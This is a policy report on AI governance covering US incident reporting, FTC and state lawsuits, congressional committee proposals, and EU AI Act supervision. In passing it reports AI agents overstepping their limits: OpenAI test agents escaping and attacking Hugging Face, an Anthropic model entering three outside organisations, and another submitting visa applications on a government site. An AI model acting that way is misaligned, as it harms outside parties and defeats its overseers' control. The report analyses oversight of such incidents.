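On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. The department had processed none of them. The next day the Force's leaders said that AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the duty or punish a company that ignored it.

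The declaration may still work for a time, because companies that want federal contracts or fear an investigation have good reasons to obey it. But like the climate office that Browner ran, it rests on the president's influence, and a company that refused could argue that it had broken no statute. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force, at its first formal meeting on 15 October, gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a reporting system for developers. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

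Ferguson's two roles could also conflict. The FTC is investigating companies that have signed an accord with the White House, and the Force he helps to lead exists partly to keep the United States ahead in AI. This conflict would be weaker than the one inside the Atomic Energy Commission, because the FTC does not promote AI and a court would have to judge any contested case. But companies might reasonably wonder whether staying on good terms with the Force affects how the FTC treats them.

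### Is existing law enough?

In April 2023 the FTC, the Justice Department and two other agencies said that their existing powers applied to automated systems. People who think these powers are enough can now point to the response to the Hugging Face incident. Within four months, without a new federal law, officials had obtained documents and begun a lawsuit that could change how OpenAI works. General laws also adapt to a technology that changes every few months, whereas a statute written around the models of 2023 might already be out of date. And a regulator that had to approve experiments could slow useful ones, including tests meant to find dangerous abilities before criminals do.

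Consumer law is a poor substitute for safety law. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must generally show that it caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect its customers' data or services, and Hugging Face reported limited damage. These facts weaken a case under consumer law, even though an engineer would treat the incident as a near miss and a reason to tighten the rules.

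Deception cases have a different weakness because they depend on what a company has promised. OpenAI had published a good deal about its safety practices, so officials could compare its statements with its conduct. A developer that promised nothing would be harder to sue, like a broadband company that openly slows its rivals' traffic. Relying on deception cases could therefore discourage companies from making commitments.

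Broad powers also let officials choose whom to pursue. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought this appeared to confirm Anthropic's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence is thin, since the agency said people at other AI companies had received demands too. A specialised regulator could also favour some companies, though published safety standards would make this easier to detect. Pusateri's complaint that California singled out OpenAI supports the same conclusion. If every major lab has the problem, a rule covering all of them makes more sense than suing one.

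The case for relying on existing law also depends heavily on the states. Florida filed the first state suit against OpenAI in June 2026, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The suit relied on consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance law and sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At least eight states were suing over such harms by the time California filed over the break-in. Trump's 2025 order concerns state laws on AI, so suits under general consumer law can continue. If Congress preempted state AI rules, the wording of the federal law would determine whether these suits could go on.

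## AI in the US Congress: overlapping committees and proposals for a new one

Only Congress can write a federal AI law that limits the states, and at least 15 of its committees can claim jurisdiction over part of the subject. Since 2023 party leaders have tried forums, a task force and a party commission, none of which could write bills. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and several of them want a new committee for AI. Its effect would depend mainly on whether it could write bills and whether the older committees had to give up their own power to write AI bills.

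### Claims through agencies

The House and Senate defined most committee jurisdictions long before AI mattered. Committees therefore usually claim jurisdiction over it through an agency they oversee. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI, publishes a guide to these claims for congressional staff. The May 2026 edition covers seven House and eight Senate committees.

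| Part of AI policy | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models (Commerce Department's standards institute) | Science | Commerce |
| Consumer protection (FTC) | Energy and Commerce | Commerce |
| Exports of chips and models | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| Cybersecurity (CISA) | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Courts, law enforcement and copyright | Judiciary | Judiciary |
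| Research at the Energy Department's laboratories | Science | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Spy agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Agreements with other countries | Foreign Affairs | Foreign Relations |

The House and Senate divide responsibility for AI differently. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees both the FTC and the institute that tests AI models, while the House assigns them to separate committees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let the president require a licence to export dangerous AI systems. In the Senate, export controls belong to the Banking Committee, whose members mostly joined it to work on banks and housing.

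The guide's count of fifteen is low because it leaves out the House committees on agriculture, education and taxes, which also received the American Leadership in AI Act.

When members choose an agency to carry out an AI bill, they also help determine which committee handles it. The Senate Commerce and House Science committees each approved a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute, or a similar body, in statute. Members of the Senate Energy Committee instead wanted the Energy Department to assess AI risks. Two members of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, proposed an independent body to license the most advanced models. De Figueiredo's model, in which members draft bills partly to win jurisdiction, predicts this pattern, but members may also prefer the agency they know best. Congress never passed a statute establishing the institute,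 so the Trump administration could rename it in 2025 without congressional approval.

The FRONTIER Act also leaves committee jurisdiction unclear. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and it stalled in committee. Their revisions of 19 November would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, a natural place for it because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is already there. The House Science Committee would have the best claim to oversee the office if the office grew out of the Center, and the Foreign Affairs Committee would if the office worked mainly through export licences. Energy and Commerce could claim it in either case, because it has jurisdiction over the whole department.

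By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were asking congressional leaders to hold a vote on theirs. Leaders can bring a bill to the floor without a committee's approval, but this can give members who had no part in writing it a reason to oppose it, as happened in the Senate with Harry Reid's cybersecurity bill of 2012.

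### Forums, a task force and a commission

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators, two of them Republicans, organised nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums. The guests included academics, union leaders, civil rights groups and the heads of the largest technology companies. Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings alone would be too slow for a technology that changed so quickly.

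The forums brought together many senators, whatever committees they sat on, but the public could not watch. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy "a consequential mistake". They lead a research group on AI policy and had objected to the plan in June 2023, before the meetings began. The secrecy also matters for jurisdiction, because a committee hearing creates a public record that supporters of a bill can later cite, and the forums created little of that.

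In May 2024, after almost a year of meetings, Schumer's group published a roadmap of priorities. It suggested, for example, that committees protect children from online harm caused by AI and consider banning the use of AI for social scoring, in which a government rates people by their behaviour. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the roadmap did not propose specific legislation. It left the bills to the existing committees, whose chairs had no duty to act on the advice.

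In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) announced a House task force on AI that would consult the committees of jurisdiction. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed twelve members from the main committees with a claim to AI policy, according to Jeffries's office (2024). Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led the task force. Its report made 89 recommendations and favoured leaving most regulation to the agencies that already oversee each industry. The task force published the report on 17 December 2024, less than three weeks before it ended along with that Congress.

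In early 2025 Obernolte told Axios that he was pushing for something more durable, a House select committee on AI, and that existing committees were resisting because they feared it would take their jurisdiction. He said that was not the aim, and that he did not mind if the House then sent the resulting bills to two or three standing committees: "I just think we need a nucleus to get it launched."

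The proposal failed anyway. Chairs had some reason to doubt the assurance. King found that the committee that works on a new subject early often controls it later, even if the written rules don't change. If a select committee drafted every AI bill for two years, members of Congress, companies and agencies would go to it first, and its own members would have a strong case for making it permanent.

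In December 2025 Jeffries announced a commission made up only of House Democrats and accused Republicans of abandoning the bipartisan task force. Its leaders are Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee (Zoe Lofgren's office, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). Lofgren and Frank Pallone became co-chairs because they are the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees. The commission was to write the party's AI agenda, teach other Democrats about AI and meet industry, academics and civil society groups (Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence*).

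Including Lofgren and Pallone was sensible because they were most likely to chair the two committees if Democrats won. But the commission was a party body that could not issue subpoenas or vote on a bill, and Republicans had no part in the result.

### The dispute over state laws

Disputes over whether federal law should override state AI laws have done more to stop general AI bills than overlapping committee jurisdiction has. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision, written by the Energy and Commerce Committee alone, that would have kept states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to pressure states through federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

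Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill. In a letter published by Representative Matsui's office (2025), members of Congress told the leaders of both chambers that they strongly opposed including it. The final bill left the moratorium out, and President Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December.

In March 2026 the Trump administration published a framework for a national AI law. On the same day Speaker Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and the chairs of the House Energy and Commerce, Judiciary and Science committees promised to act on it (House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026)). These three committees have the largest claims to a general AI bill in the House, so their chairs could have settled most jurisdictional questions among themselves.

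The agreement did not produce a common bill. In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Scalise supported preemption but did not say how long it should last or which laws it should cover.

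Democrats were divided too. The leaders of the House Democratic commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. The country's largest union federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that works on AI safety, opposed the preemption. Trahan presented the draft as balancing the need to manage the threats from AI against the risk of smothering innovation. Lieu agreed that the matter was urgent but said a bill first needed broad support.

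A law on AI development governs how a company builds and tests a model, not how a bank or hospital uses it. California's rules on catastrophic risks would probably count as such a law. The three-year limit makes preemption easier to accept, because states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing more. But if the federal rules that replace the state laws are weak, three years is a long time to rely on them, because the technology changes every few months.

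Committee structure does not explain these defeats. The 2025 moratorium needed only one House committee's approval, and the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. In 2026, members of the same party disagreed about how much state law to displace, as they had over the privacy bills.

### What a new committee would change

To compare the proposals for a new committee, suppose a bill requires independent tests of powerful AI models before release, and the House would normally send it to the Science, Energy and Commerce, and Homeland Security committees.

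An AI bill claimed by three House committees would still go to all three if the House created a select committee that could only hold hearings and make recommendations. If the select committee could also write bills while the others kept their claims, the bill would go to four committees, and one more chair could delay it. If the House gave the new committee sole jurisdiction over AI, the bill would go only to that committee. Only this last option removes a veto, and it requires the existing chairs to accept a loss of jurisdiction or a majority to overrule them.

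Congress could also keep its existing committees and coordinate them through a temporary one, as the House did in 1977. Speaker Tip O'Neill sent President Carter's energy plan to five House committees with a deadline, and a temporary committee with members from all five then combined their work for the floor. The standing committees could still shape the plan, but none could delay it indefinitely, and the House passed it that August. The House procedure did little to resolve disagreement in the Senate, which divided the plan into separate bills, and Congress did not finish until October 1978.

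### Senate select committees

In September 2026 Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate's two party leaders to support a select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, both parties would share the committee's membership and leadership, and it would have the power to issue subpoenas. It would hold hearings on national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections and AI's energy use, and then produce "actionable legislative recommendations".

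Under this description, the committee would recommend legislation but other committees would still have to approve it, so the number of committees able to block a bill would stay the same. In November Gallego presented a single committee as a way to speed up technology legislation (The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026)). It could do that by settling disagreements before a bill reached the other committees, but the 2024 roadmap also consisted of recommendations, and committees were free to ignore it.

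The stronger argument for Gallego's plan is that a committee devoted to AI would have more time to investigate. Standing committees can also issue subpoenas, but their staff have to follow other subjects too, such as airlines, immigration or banks. An AI committee could have spent the whole autumn on the break-in at Hugging Face, instead of leaving several panels and individual senators to write to OpenAI separately.

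Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, also called for a bipartisan select committee in September, saying that Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea again after the election, when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats. On 19 November he wrote to both candidates, asking for a plan for AI regulation from the first day and suggesting a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). It would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" and keep public attention on AI. He did not say whether the committee could write bills.

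A new AI committee meant to complement the existing ones probably could not take bills away from them. The House's climate committee under Edward Markey had a similar role, and climate legislation still had to come from a standing committee.

### Joint committees

Van Hollen replied to Hickenlooper on 22 November with a plan to first pass bills that already had support from both parties, then set up a bipartisan joint committee, and have the existing committees oversee the industry. He wanted a joint committee because AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The joint committee would hear from a range of experts and develop longer-term legislation.

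His immediate agenda included mandatory independent evaluations of leading companies' models. He also wanted developers to be liable for risks from internal work, not only from released products, according to the letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026). Such a law might have applied to the July test, in which OpenAI's agents escaped before the company had released anything.

"Develop" could mean that the joint committee would draft a text for ordinary committees in both chambers to approve, or that it would send bills directly to both floors, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. The first version would leave every existing veto in place, though members would at least start from one bill instead of two. The second would require both chambers to agree to refer their AI bills to the joint committee. Van Hollen wants to strengthen the existing committees, which suggests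 the first, weaker version.

He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Such an office raises no question of jurisdiction because it has no power over bills, and all the committees could use the same experts.

*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, a plan from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, focuses more narrowly on the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. The think tank considers this danger urgent enough to justify a committee of both chambers.

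Congress can give a joint select committee unusual power. In 2011 it created one to reduce the budget deficit, with six members from each chamber and equal numbers from each party. If a majority of the committee had agreed on a bill, both chambers would have had to vote on it by a fixed date, without amendments or a filibuster. But the members could not agree, and the committee sent no bill to either chamber. A similar committee on AI would have to settle the preemption of state AI laws among its own members, and an equal split between the parties would let either side stop a bill.

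Members who now want a joint committee on AI cannot count on the shared aims that helped the atomic energy committee avoid such deadlocks. They also could not easily keep other committees out. A bill on AI in hospitals, for example, is also a health bill, and the health committees have a stronger claim to it.

### Jeffries's select committee in the House

House Democrats have gone further than their Senate colleagues. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* that Jeffries, the party's nominee for speaker, is creating a House Select Committee on AI, and that many committees of jurisdiction may be reluctant to give up power. Obernolte met the same resistance in 2025, but he was asking his party's leaders for a committee, while Jeffries will probably be the speaker.

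A dispute in the last weeks of the old Congress shows how much members value a role in AI oversight. House Republicans arranged a private briefing for 1 December with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, about how the company's chips had reached China. They included the Foreign Affairs Committee and a select committee on China but left out the Intelligence Committee. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said that its regular intelligence briefings made its members "uniquely positioned" to question Huang. He blamed the committee's Republican chair, Rick Crawford, for the omission.

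The committee's chairman had agreed to stay out and the complaints came from Democrats, so this was not simply a fight over jurisdiction. It still shows that a committee can matter without writing bills, since the China committee cannot write them and its members attended. Himes promised that his committee would pursue the same questions in 2027, so a new AI committee would have at least one rival in questioning Nvidia.

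### Commissions of outsiders

Some proposals avoid disputes over committees by working outside them. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a commission of members of Congress, former officials, companies, public interest groups and independent experts that would report within six months. It would determine what the government should be able to do, what developers and the firms that use their models are responsible for, how all of them should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird, a fellow at the Center for American Progress, also wants independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews to start without waiting for the commission.

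Baird's model for an AI commission is the 9/11 Commission. Congress enacted that commission's ideas on sharing intelligence but mostly resisted its advice on committees. Baird suggests that the AI commission include leaders of the committees for technology, commerce and national security. This would help it turn its advice into bills, as the Solarium Commission did.

Cruz and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, have proposed a more modest body. Their bill would create a commission in the legislative branch to advise Congress on the ethics of AI and other new technologies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*. The commission would have no power to regulate. Neither it nor Baird's commission could hold up a bill, so no chair would lose anything by supporting them, but the existing committees would still do the legislating.

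### The Congress of January 2027

The new Congress convenes on 3 January, with Democrats controlling both chambers and their subpoena power. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are collecting the technology inquiries that lawmakers have promised, and so far these cover AI companies, data centres and surveillance, among other subjects. Democrats voted 251 to 11 to nominate Jeffries for speaker (Mesa 2026, *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*), but the full House still has to elect him. Bills from the old Congress will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

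In the Senate, Schumer defeated Van Hollen for majority leader on 1 December, and both said afterwards that they were ready to work together (ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026)). Twelve senators voted for Van Hollen (Lee's *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (2026)). The joint committee's most prominent supporter thus lost the chance to set the agenda. Before the vote, Schumer's spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on "comprehensive legislation", which suggests that he means to work through the existing committees. In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating the best way to act quickly (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026)).

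The House still has to decide what its select committee may do. A simple majority can set the committee's powers, often in the rules the House adopts in the first days of a new Congress, and the incoming chairs can bargain over those powers beforehand. Lofgren, who is seeking the chair of the Science Committee (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026)), helped lead the Democratic commission, so she would know the new committee's likely agenda well. Lieu expected the commission to give Jeffries its framework by the end of the year, and either committee could use that framework as a first draft.

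A Senate select committee would be harder to create, because opponents could filibuster the resolution that sets it up, and supporters would then need 60 votes to end debate. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. Most AI bills face the same 60-vote threshold, whichever committee writes them. Van Hollen wanted to change Senate procedure so that bills opposed by powerful companies could not languish indefinitely (Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). Unless the Senate makes such a change, a general AI law will need some Republican votes there as well as President Trump's signature, and getting both will probably require some preemption of state laws.

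## AI in the European Union: a central office for models, national authorities for uses

Unlike Congress, the European Union has passed a general AI law, the AI Act of 2024. The act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, from the systems that companies build with them, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models for all 27 member states through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most of the systems, and many of these authorities already regulated the product or industry concerned. The AI Office has legal power over the companies that make models, a power no US agency has. But when a product fails because of the model inside it, the national regulator may need the AI Office's help to find out why.

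### Two committees in charge of one bill

The European Parliament also divides its work among committees. In June 2020, it created a temporary special committee on AI. Like the House select committee on climate, this committee could hold hearings but not write legislation. After the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, several standing committees argued for months over who should handle it. The internal market committee claimed it because the Commission had modelled the bill on product safety law, and the civil liberties committee did so because the bill covered police use of facial recognition.

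The leaders of Parliament's political groups settle such disputes, and in December 2021 they put both committees in charge. Each committee appointed a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and negotiates for it. The internal market committee chose Brando Benifei, and the civil liberties committee chose Dragoș Tudorache, who had chaired the special committee. The two committees voted together on a single text, so neither could hold the bill back alone, as a primary committee in the US House can. Three other committees had a say over particular articles.

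The dispute took more than seven months to settle, which accounts for only part of the three years between the proposal and the Act's entry into force. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, six months after the national governments agreed on theirs, but much of the later delay had other causes. Members proposed more than 3,000 amendments, and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 they wrote new rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy then resisted strict rules of that kind until shortly before the final deal in December 2023.

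Joint leadership can also be quick. The same two committees led Parliament's work on the first amendments to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus. It became law less than eight months after it was proposed. But it was shorter than the Act, and lawmakers had to finish before duties they wanted to postpone took effect.

The effect on quality is harder to judge. Parliament required public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before using it. This brought a civil liberties concern into a product law but partly repeated an assessment that data protection law already required.

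### Who supervises what

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to assign the work to the AI Office, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Every maker of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document how the model works. Makers of the most advanced models must also test for large-scale dangers, which the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

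The Act bans a few uses of AI systems and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those in medical devices, hiring and lending. The European Commission's *Article 74* sets out who supervises them. Product regulators normally handle AI in the products they already oversee, and financial supervisors handle its use in banking. Data protection authorities, or equally independent bodies, handle its use by the police. A government that names several authorities must choose one as the single point of contact.

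A European AI Board, with one representative from each member state, helps the authorities act consistently. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, notes that researchers describe the board's role as only advisory and coordinating, and that they expect uneven enforcement because national authorities still do most of the work.

Under European data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads on cross-border cases, so Ireland supervises many of the largest American technology firms. The AI Act instead gives the supervision of models to the AI Office, so it does not depend on the staff or willingness of one national authority. The AI Office also runs programmes to help European companies develop and use AI, which gives it a milder form of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating an industry. However, most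 of the leading models come from American companies, so critics may be more likely to accuse the office of favouring European firms than of protecting the companies it supervises.

### A hospital tool built on another company's model

Suppose a small company sells hospitals a tool that reads patients' notes and warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool relies on a general-purpose model from a much larger company. Because the tool influences diagnosis, it is a medical device that an independent assessor must check before sale, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The AI omnibus postponed most high-risk duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028, but the rules for general-purpose models already apply.

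Before selling the tool, the small company must show that the tool is accurate and safe, even though it did not train the model. Article 53 of the Act requires the model's maker to give the company enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. Makers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt from this duty unless the model is among the most advanced. Article 25 will also require a written agreement between the two companies on information and technical access, and the omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The assessor can then check the tool against medical device law and the AI Act in one procedure.

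If the model's maker withholds the documentation, the toolmaker can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July.

Now suppose that the larger company updates its model and the tool starts to miss cases of sepsis. Several parties can demand information.

| Who asks | Whom they ask | What they can demand |
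|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Model's maker | Documentation on the model, and any access the two companies agreed on |
| Medical device regulator | Toolmaker | Documents and the data used to develop the tool; its source code if these are not enough |
| Medical device regulator | Model's maker | The model's technical documentation |
| Medical device regulator | AI Office | Information on the model that the regulator could not get by itself |
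| AI Office | Model's maker | Documents, access for testing, and changes to the model |

According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the regulator must try to get the information itself before it asks the AI Office, which then has at most 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This gives a health regulator a route to the model's maker that many American sector regulators lack. But the AI Office may not know which details matter for sepsis.

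The medical device regulator can take the tool off the market without waiting for an explanation. The same fault may be affecting tools in other countries, but the regulator has to ask the Commission to order the model's maker to fix the model.

The AI Act mostly leaves reports of injuries from medical devices to medical device law, so a device maker does not have to report the same injury twice. But the AI Office may not learn that a model is failing in hospitals unless a regulator passes the report on. Makers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the office, although they may not know what happened to a patient.

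According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines. For example, the small company might train the model further on patients' notes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this would make the company the legal provider of a model only in exceptional cases. Usually it would be responsible only for the tool.

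### When one company makes both

The original wording of Article 75, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* reproduces, let the AI Office supervise any system whose maker had also made the model. The omnibus made this power exclusive but added exceptions, including medical devices, critical infrastructure, and systems that banks and police forces provide.

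The national medical device regulator would therefore still oversee the sepsis tool even if the larger company made it. The regulator's work would be easier in one respect, because one company would hold the documents on both the tool and the model. The AI Office would still enforce the rules for the model.

If the larger company makes both the model and a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, only the AI Office supervises it as the program's maker. If the small company builds a nearly identical program on the same model, a national authority supervises the small company. In both cases, a national authority supervises the hospital that uses the program.

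The central office has exclusive power so that it can judge a chatbot and the model inside it together. The exceptions keep medical and financial expertise involved in oversight, but companies and patients have to understand a fairly complicated rule to know which authority is responsible.

### Most countries named their authorities late

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Seven months later, the Commission's list named a contact point for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin. The other countries may have chosen an authority without finishing the formalities. Of the eight, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked the choices of Spain, Luxembourg and Slovenia as awaiting final adoption.

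The member states' choices show little agreement on which kind of authority should oversee AI. Italy named its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection body, Lithuania its communications regulator and Luxembourg its data protection authority. Spain had created a new agency for AI. Ireland named its enterprise minister, whose department also promotes business.

EU lawmakers cited slow work on technical standards and national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. These duties, which cover systems for hiring and similar uses, were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on sale by then will mostly be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. The bans on the most harmful uses have applied since February 2025, but in a country that has not designated an authority, nobody has a clear duty to enforce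 most of them.

### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require changes, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff the week enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

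The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. More than 30 companies received them. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two lines of inquiry, one into the safety of the most advanced models and the other into copyright and training data.

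OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public twelve days before the new powers began. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told OpenAI and Anthropic to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

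In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

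Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI was testing experimental models. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that agents that attacked another company were no longer confined to a laboratory. If the exemption applies, the EU has a gap similar to the American one, because the AI Office could not have stopped the test.

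Companies have some duties before they release a model. According to the European Commission, they must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The notice could prompt questions, but a company does not need the AI Office's permission to continue development.

The AI Office has moved faster than most national authorities, partly because it supervises far fewer companies. But its announcements so far have mainly been questions and warnings, so it is too early to say whether it can make a large company change a model.

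### Overlap with older laws

The European Commission acknowledged that its 2025 consultations had revealed problems in applying the Act. That November it proposed two packages of amendments, the AI omnibus and a wider Digital Omnibus covering data and cybersecurity law. Companies had complained that several laws required similar documents for the same product.

Medical device makers already have to manage risks, test their products and keep technical files. They objected to repeating much of this under the AI Act, possibly with an assessor who knew little about AI. Lawmakers answered in the omnibus that the Act deals with risks the older laws do not specifically address, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Manufacturers can also combine the two sets of paperwork.

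Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a disagreement over which products the Act should directly cover delayed the deal in April 2026. Lawmakers eventually moved industrial machinery out of most of the Act and told the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law. Medical devices stayed in, but by August 2027 the Commission must specify which duties it can limit because product law already gives equal protection. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed a separate bill that would treat medical devices much as lawmakers later treated machinery. This approach would give manufacturers one main set of rules, but regulators in each industry might interpret the AI requirements differently.

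Data protection law creates a different overlap, because the Commission's exclusive power covers only the AI Act. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI over its handling of personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month. A national authority could still take such action. The omnibus barely changes data protection law, but it lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessment when they assess effects on people's rights. Bodies that protect those rights will get documents through the AI authorities but can still question companies directly under other laws.

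The Commission also enforces the EU's law on very large online platforms, such as social networks, many of which now contain chatbots. The omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive authority under the AI Act over AI systems built into these platforms and tells it to start from the risk assessments that platforms already produce. But officials enforcing one law need the company's consent to use information they collected under the other. This protects companies from having their answers used against them in another case, but it could lead two teams inside the Commission to ask for the same facts.

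If a national authority suspects that a company has broken the rules, but only the AI Office can supervise that company, the authority can ask the office to investigate. The office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. For the systems it supervises, the office can also inspect business premises and impose daily penalties. The office has gained work without a guarantee of more staff, because the omnibus calls for adequate staffing but leaves the budget to the usual negotiations.

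### One place to report incidents

The Commission's wider Digital Omnibus proposal would create a single system for reporting cyberattacks and data breaches, because European companies, like American ones, must often report one attack to several authorities. A hospital that loses patients' records to hackers may have to send a first warning to a cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and notify the data protection authority within 72. The EU's cybersecurity agency would run the new system and pass the hospital's information to each authority. The proposal would also extend the deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to put people at high risk.

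Like the shared form for American utilities, the reporting point could save staff time during an attack. The laws' definitions and deadlines would still differ, so the hospital would have to work out which duties applied. The system would also hold details of weaknesses at hospitals, banks and power companies, which would make it a target. Under the Commission's proposal, the reporting point would not cover a missed case of sepsis, which the toolmaker would still report under medical device law.

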